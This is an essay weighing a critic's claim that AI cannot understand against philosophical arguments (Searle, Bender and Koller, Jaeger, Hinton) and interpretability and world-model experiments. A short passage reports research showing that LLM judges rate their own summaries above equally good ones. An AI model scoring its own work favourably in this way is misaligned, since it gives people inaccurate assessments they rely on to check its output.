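The reply is that hurricane track forecasts are unusually easy to check. Five days after a forecast, everybody can see where the storm went, so people soon notice if a model has started to go wrong. The retailer doesn't find out whether it was wrong to turn the applicant away.

A forecast is also only one part of a decision. An official who wants to minimise expected harm should order an evacuation when p × L > C, where p is the probability that the storm will hit, L is the harm that evacuating would prevent if it did, and C is the harm that evacuating would cause. She should act once p exceeds 5 per cent if she judges L to be twenty times C, but only once it exceeds 20 per cent if she judges L to be five times C. A better model can improve her estimate of p. A chatbot could suggest, perhaps sensibly, how to weigh lost wages and road accidents against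 drownings, but she could not tell from the storm's path whether that weighting was right. Judges face the same difficulty in sentencing, because they may later learn whether a defendant reoffended but not how much mercy he deserved.

Somebody must also be accountable for the choice. Residents can demand reasons from an official and vote her out, and a defendant can appeal against a judge's sentence. The need for accountability is a good argument for human responsibility, but it does not require a person to make every decision. A hospital is accountable for its scanners without asking doctors to redo each scan by hand. A retailer could also be accountable for its hiring software if it tested the software and gave rejected applicants a way to appeal. Accountability therefore supports Santacaterina's call for strong governance more than it supports keeping human judgement in each case.

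Much professional work falls between forecasting storm tracks and setting prison sentences, in that some results are plainly better than others but it takes a competent person to tell which. An LLM may be a biased judge of such work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that LLMs scoring summaries of news articles tended to rate their own above others that human readers considered equally good. This bias is a reason not to let a chatbot check its own shortlist, but it is a failure of performance that newer models may overcome without becoming conscious.

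The directors Santacaterina advises have to decide which work to give to AI. Katja Langenbucher, interviewed by the European Corporate Governance Institute about her paper on board decisions, says a board must ask which AI to use and what it should do. A retailer could reasonably give a program more freedom to forecast sales than to choose its managers, because the retailer can soon check the forecasts against actual sales.

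## How her view compares with other critics and with those who see understanding

Santacaterina's argument still lacks a reason why no calculation could amount to understanding. Among other critics, John Searle has offered a reason based on symbols, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller one based on training data, and Johannes Jaeger one based on living things. None of these four appears in the Metacast summary, so her agreement with them is no evidence that they influenced her.

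### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to work out which Chinese symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still has no idea what the symbols mean. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

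Santacaterina needs Searle's Chinese room argument because her complaint about "binary choices" doesn't apply to LLMs. Searle's argument doesn't depend on the kind of rules in the man's rulebook. The man could follow rules for multiplying and adding billions of graded numbers and still be no closer to knowing Chinese.

The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the man, the book and his notes together. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work in his head, so that he was the whole system, and he still would not understand the questions. But this assumes that the man would know about any understanding his calculations produced. An LLM with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions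 per token, so at one a second he would need more than 6,000 years for a single token. What he noticed along the way would be poor evidence of whether the calculation as a whole produced understanding.

The reply weakens Searle's argument but doesn't show that the system understands. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through their biology, and that a simulated brain would no more understand than a simulated fire would burn. He never identified the biological property responsible. Santacaterina has the same difficulty when she contrasts computers with the complexity of human thought.

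### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, illustrate a narrower claim with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and replies in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and can't give a useful answer.

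Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of things speakers want to communicate, which usually concern something outside language. Text supplies only the expressions, so a system that learns from text alone gets only half of each pair. In the lecture slides *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2025) contrasts this with children, who learn to speak among other people. She also shows how a speaker's meaning can go beyond the words. If a man wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella, asks if it is raining and is told "yes", he may take the answer as advice to bring the umbrella, but the person who answered can fairly say that she gave no advice.

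Veena Dwivedi (2025), who measures people's brainwaves as they read or listen to sentences, objects that text isn't the same thing as language. She gives the example of Hindi and Urdu speakers, who can understand each other in conversation although they use different scripts. This shows that writing is a partial record of language, but a learner might still reconstruct much of the language from it.

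In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill similarly argue that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. The word "unicorn" has a meaning even though nobody can point to one, and text contains a great deal about how it relates to "horse", "horn" and "myth". If they are right, the octopus could learn part of the meaning from the cable.

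Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained on form alone, a premise that also fits today's systems less well. Many LLMs now process images, and developers reward them for code that passes tests, so they can learn something about what code does as well as how it looks. The argument therefore doesn't rule out understanding in these systems. The bear example doesn't settle much any more either. A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but people have written so much about bears that it may be repeating what they wrote.

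Santacaterina shares their concern with meaning but does not explain what meaning is. The "Semantics" chapter of her Machine Learning Street Talk interview lasts only about ninety seconds. She is closer to Bender on ethics. Bender's slides cite research by Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who say that comparing brains to computers gives people too little credit and computers too much. Santacaterina's warning that automating complex human decisions can dehumanise people reflects a similar concern, and it does not depend on the octopus argument.

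### Jaeger's argument from agency

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from biology. A bacterium constantly makes and repairs its own parts, and it dies if it stops. This gives it a goal that nobody assigned, to stay alive, so it swims towards food and away from poison. Jaeger calls this natural agency and says it requires no thought or intention. An algorithm always gets its goal from outside, even when the goal is as general as completing text.

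Jaeger adds that computer engineers separate software from hardware as far as they can, whereas an organism has no such division. An organism also lives in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and ambiguous and it must first work out what the problem is, while an algorithm operates in a small world made entirely of well-defined data. He counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so he concludes that no purely algorithmic system will achieve it. If AGI is ever created, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

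One can object that the bacterium didn't choose its goal either. Natural selection produced that goal, much as training produces a chatbot's tendencies. Jaeger could answer that the bacterium's activity keeps it alive, while nothing in a chatbot's reply keeps the chatbot going. That difference is real and bears on lived understanding, because it concerns what is at stake for the system. But it doesn't show that a system with nothing at stake cannot represent heat or distance. Jaeger himself holds that a bacterium has agency without thought, so he still has to show why thought would require agency.

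The mathematics of 2026 doesn't refute him, because he accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks. His claim that an algorithm does not have a model of the world but merely is a model of something is more open to challenge, because researchers can look inside a network for parts that represent things in the world.

Jaeger and Santacaterina both doubt AGI, and both think its supporters underestimate what people are. Jaeger gives self-maintenance as a reason, while the summary of Santacaterina's interview only lists traits such as empathy and intuition. The interview's chapters "What Life Is" and "Agency" together last about fifteen minutes, but the summary mentions human agency only as something to protect.

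### Hinton's case for understanding

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks LLMs do understand what they say. In the Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he argued that a network has to understand a question to predict the next word of a good answer. He had given GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone.

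Hinton also explains how he thinks LLMs understand language, using a small network he trained in the 1980s on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "mother", the network had to name the relative. It developed internal features for nationality, generation and branch of the family, although nobody had supplied those categories. Hinton thinks that LLMs do the same on a much larger scale, turning words into features and learning how the features interact, and that this is also the best available model of how people understand language. He doesn't accept that chatbots' inventions prove they lack understanding, because people also fill gaps in their memories with plausible but false details.

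Hinton's position conflicts directly with Santacaterina's, because she contrasts processing data with understanding, while he sees understanding as a kind of processing. The paint puzzle is evidence of behavioural understanding, but very little, since it is only one puzzle. His account of features is a claim about function, and researchers have to look inside an LLM to test it. The further claim that people understand in the same way would also need evidence about brains.

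### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then Austin as the capital of Texas.

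To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million features, which are easier to read than the network's own components. Many of them respond to one recognisable idea. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, it answered "Sacramento".

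This is the kind of test needed to assess functional understanding, and the model passed it, though it used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

In July 2026 Anthropic followed this up with a larger set of questions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the network's numbers at one layer affects the numbers at the last layer:

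J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and the average is over positions in a thousand pieces of text. The researchers used J(ℓ) to find, for each word in the vocabulary, an internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, its "spider" pattern is active, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

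Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animal took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it, and that the "spider" pattern does not already contain the number 8.

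Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes one swap of France for China that changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In a wider test that also covered months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Countries worked best and numbers worst, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the method finds the wrong patterns for them.

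*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that process both images and text. Researchers gave a model an image of the Canadian flag and asked it to name the region containing the country's capital. After they altered its internal representation of the country, its answer changed from Ottawa, Ontario, to Athens, Attica.

If "understand" is meant in its functional sense, these results count against a blanket claim that AI only processes data. But such understanding is uneven. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models could recall two facts separately but failed to combine them, sometimes because later layers didn't use the linking fact that earlier layers had retrieved.

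Another experiment gives some support to Santacaterina's view. When the Anthropic researchers removed the most active of these word patterns, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, so a personnel officer would be wrong to trust a paragraph because it reads well.

### Planets without Newton

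Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts well has also found the law behind its data. They trained a fairly small one, which was not an LLM, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from the shapes of their ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force:

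F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The force F between a planet and its sun grows with their masses, m₁ and m₂, and shrinks with the square of the distance r between them.

The researchers trained the network further on examples of this force and had it predict the rest. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, and it found a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple comparison model, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

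They also ran a small test on three LLMs, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The LLMs' predictions were mostly poor, but the researchers didn't say in the prompt that the numbers to predict were forces.

Two papers from February 2026 offer different explanations of the failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute it to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network started training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network was given. Its internal states encoded the dimensions of Kepler's ellipses almost perfectly when it was given 100 positions, and Newton's forces almost perfectly when it was given only two. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range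 predictions, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the one without Newton's law.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test. They repeated the orbit experiment and, before any further training, used a simple linear formula to estimate the force from the network's internal activity. The estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of formula applied to the raw positions. After Vafa and colleagues' extra training, the correlation fell to 0.05. The extra examples all had a star of the same mass, and training on such a narrow set seems to have erased what the network had encoded about speed and distance.

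This is only a partial defence of the network. Squaring 0.91 shows that the formula captured about 83 per cent of the variation in force, which is a good approximation but not Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also point out that finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Internò and colleagues read the force from the network but did not test whether swapping it for another changed the predicted orbit. A swap of this kind made the Dallas result persuasive.

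The orbit experiment supports Santacaterina's practical warning better than her general claim that AI systems do not understand or think. Liu and colleagues suspect that a system that only fits curves to its training data will fail in situations unlike that data, while one that has found the mechanism can cope. The retailer's hiring records contained a pattern that could be fitted in this way, but it stopped being useful when the company dropped its fixed rota.

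| Argument or result | Sense of understanding | Santacaterina's claim that it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Functional: denies that a program is ever enough | Formal rules cannot capture human thought |
| Octopus | Functional: limits what text alone can teach | AI cannot generate new meaning |
| Jaeger on agency | Lived | Forecasts of AGI neglect human complexity |
| Hinton | Behavioural and functional | AI processes data but does not understand |
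| Dallas and its follow-ups | Functional | The same claim, which they contradict for some questions |
| Orbits | Functional | Reliance on past data leads to wrong decisions |

### Consciousness and the body

None of these experiments shows whether an LLM has any experience. Hinton thinks that some AI systems may already have it. In several talks he has imagined a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm that it uses to point at an object. Someone puts a prism in front of the camera, so the arm points to the wrong place. When told about the prism, the chatbot says it had the subjective experience that the object was off to one side. Hinton argues that the chatbot would be using "subjective experience" as people do, to describe how the world would have to be for its perception to be correct.

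This may be a fair account of illusions, but it fits pain badly. The cook's burn hurts even though she perceives the pan correctly. An account of mistaken perception leaves out the part of lived understanding that Santacaterina's argument most depends on.

A theory of consciousness from neuroscience challenges her view more seriously. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) apply it to Claude in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on Anthropic's study of word patterns. They hold that many specialised systems in the brain work unconsciously, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can read. On their theory consciousness is "nothing more, nothing less" than this, so a machine could have it. They see close parallels in Claude, which has few word patterns and can report them and use them for many tasks. Many philosophers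 would object that making information widely available is not the same as feeling anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that.

Even so, Dehaene and Naccache advise caution in comparing Claude with a human mind. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own past, and its network lacks the self-sustaining activity that continues in a resting brain. These differences are more specific than anything in Santacaterina's preface, and Jaeger also cites the lack of a body. But engineers can put a model in a robot or give it a permanent store of memories, so such differences are better evidence that machines are not yet like us than that they never can be.
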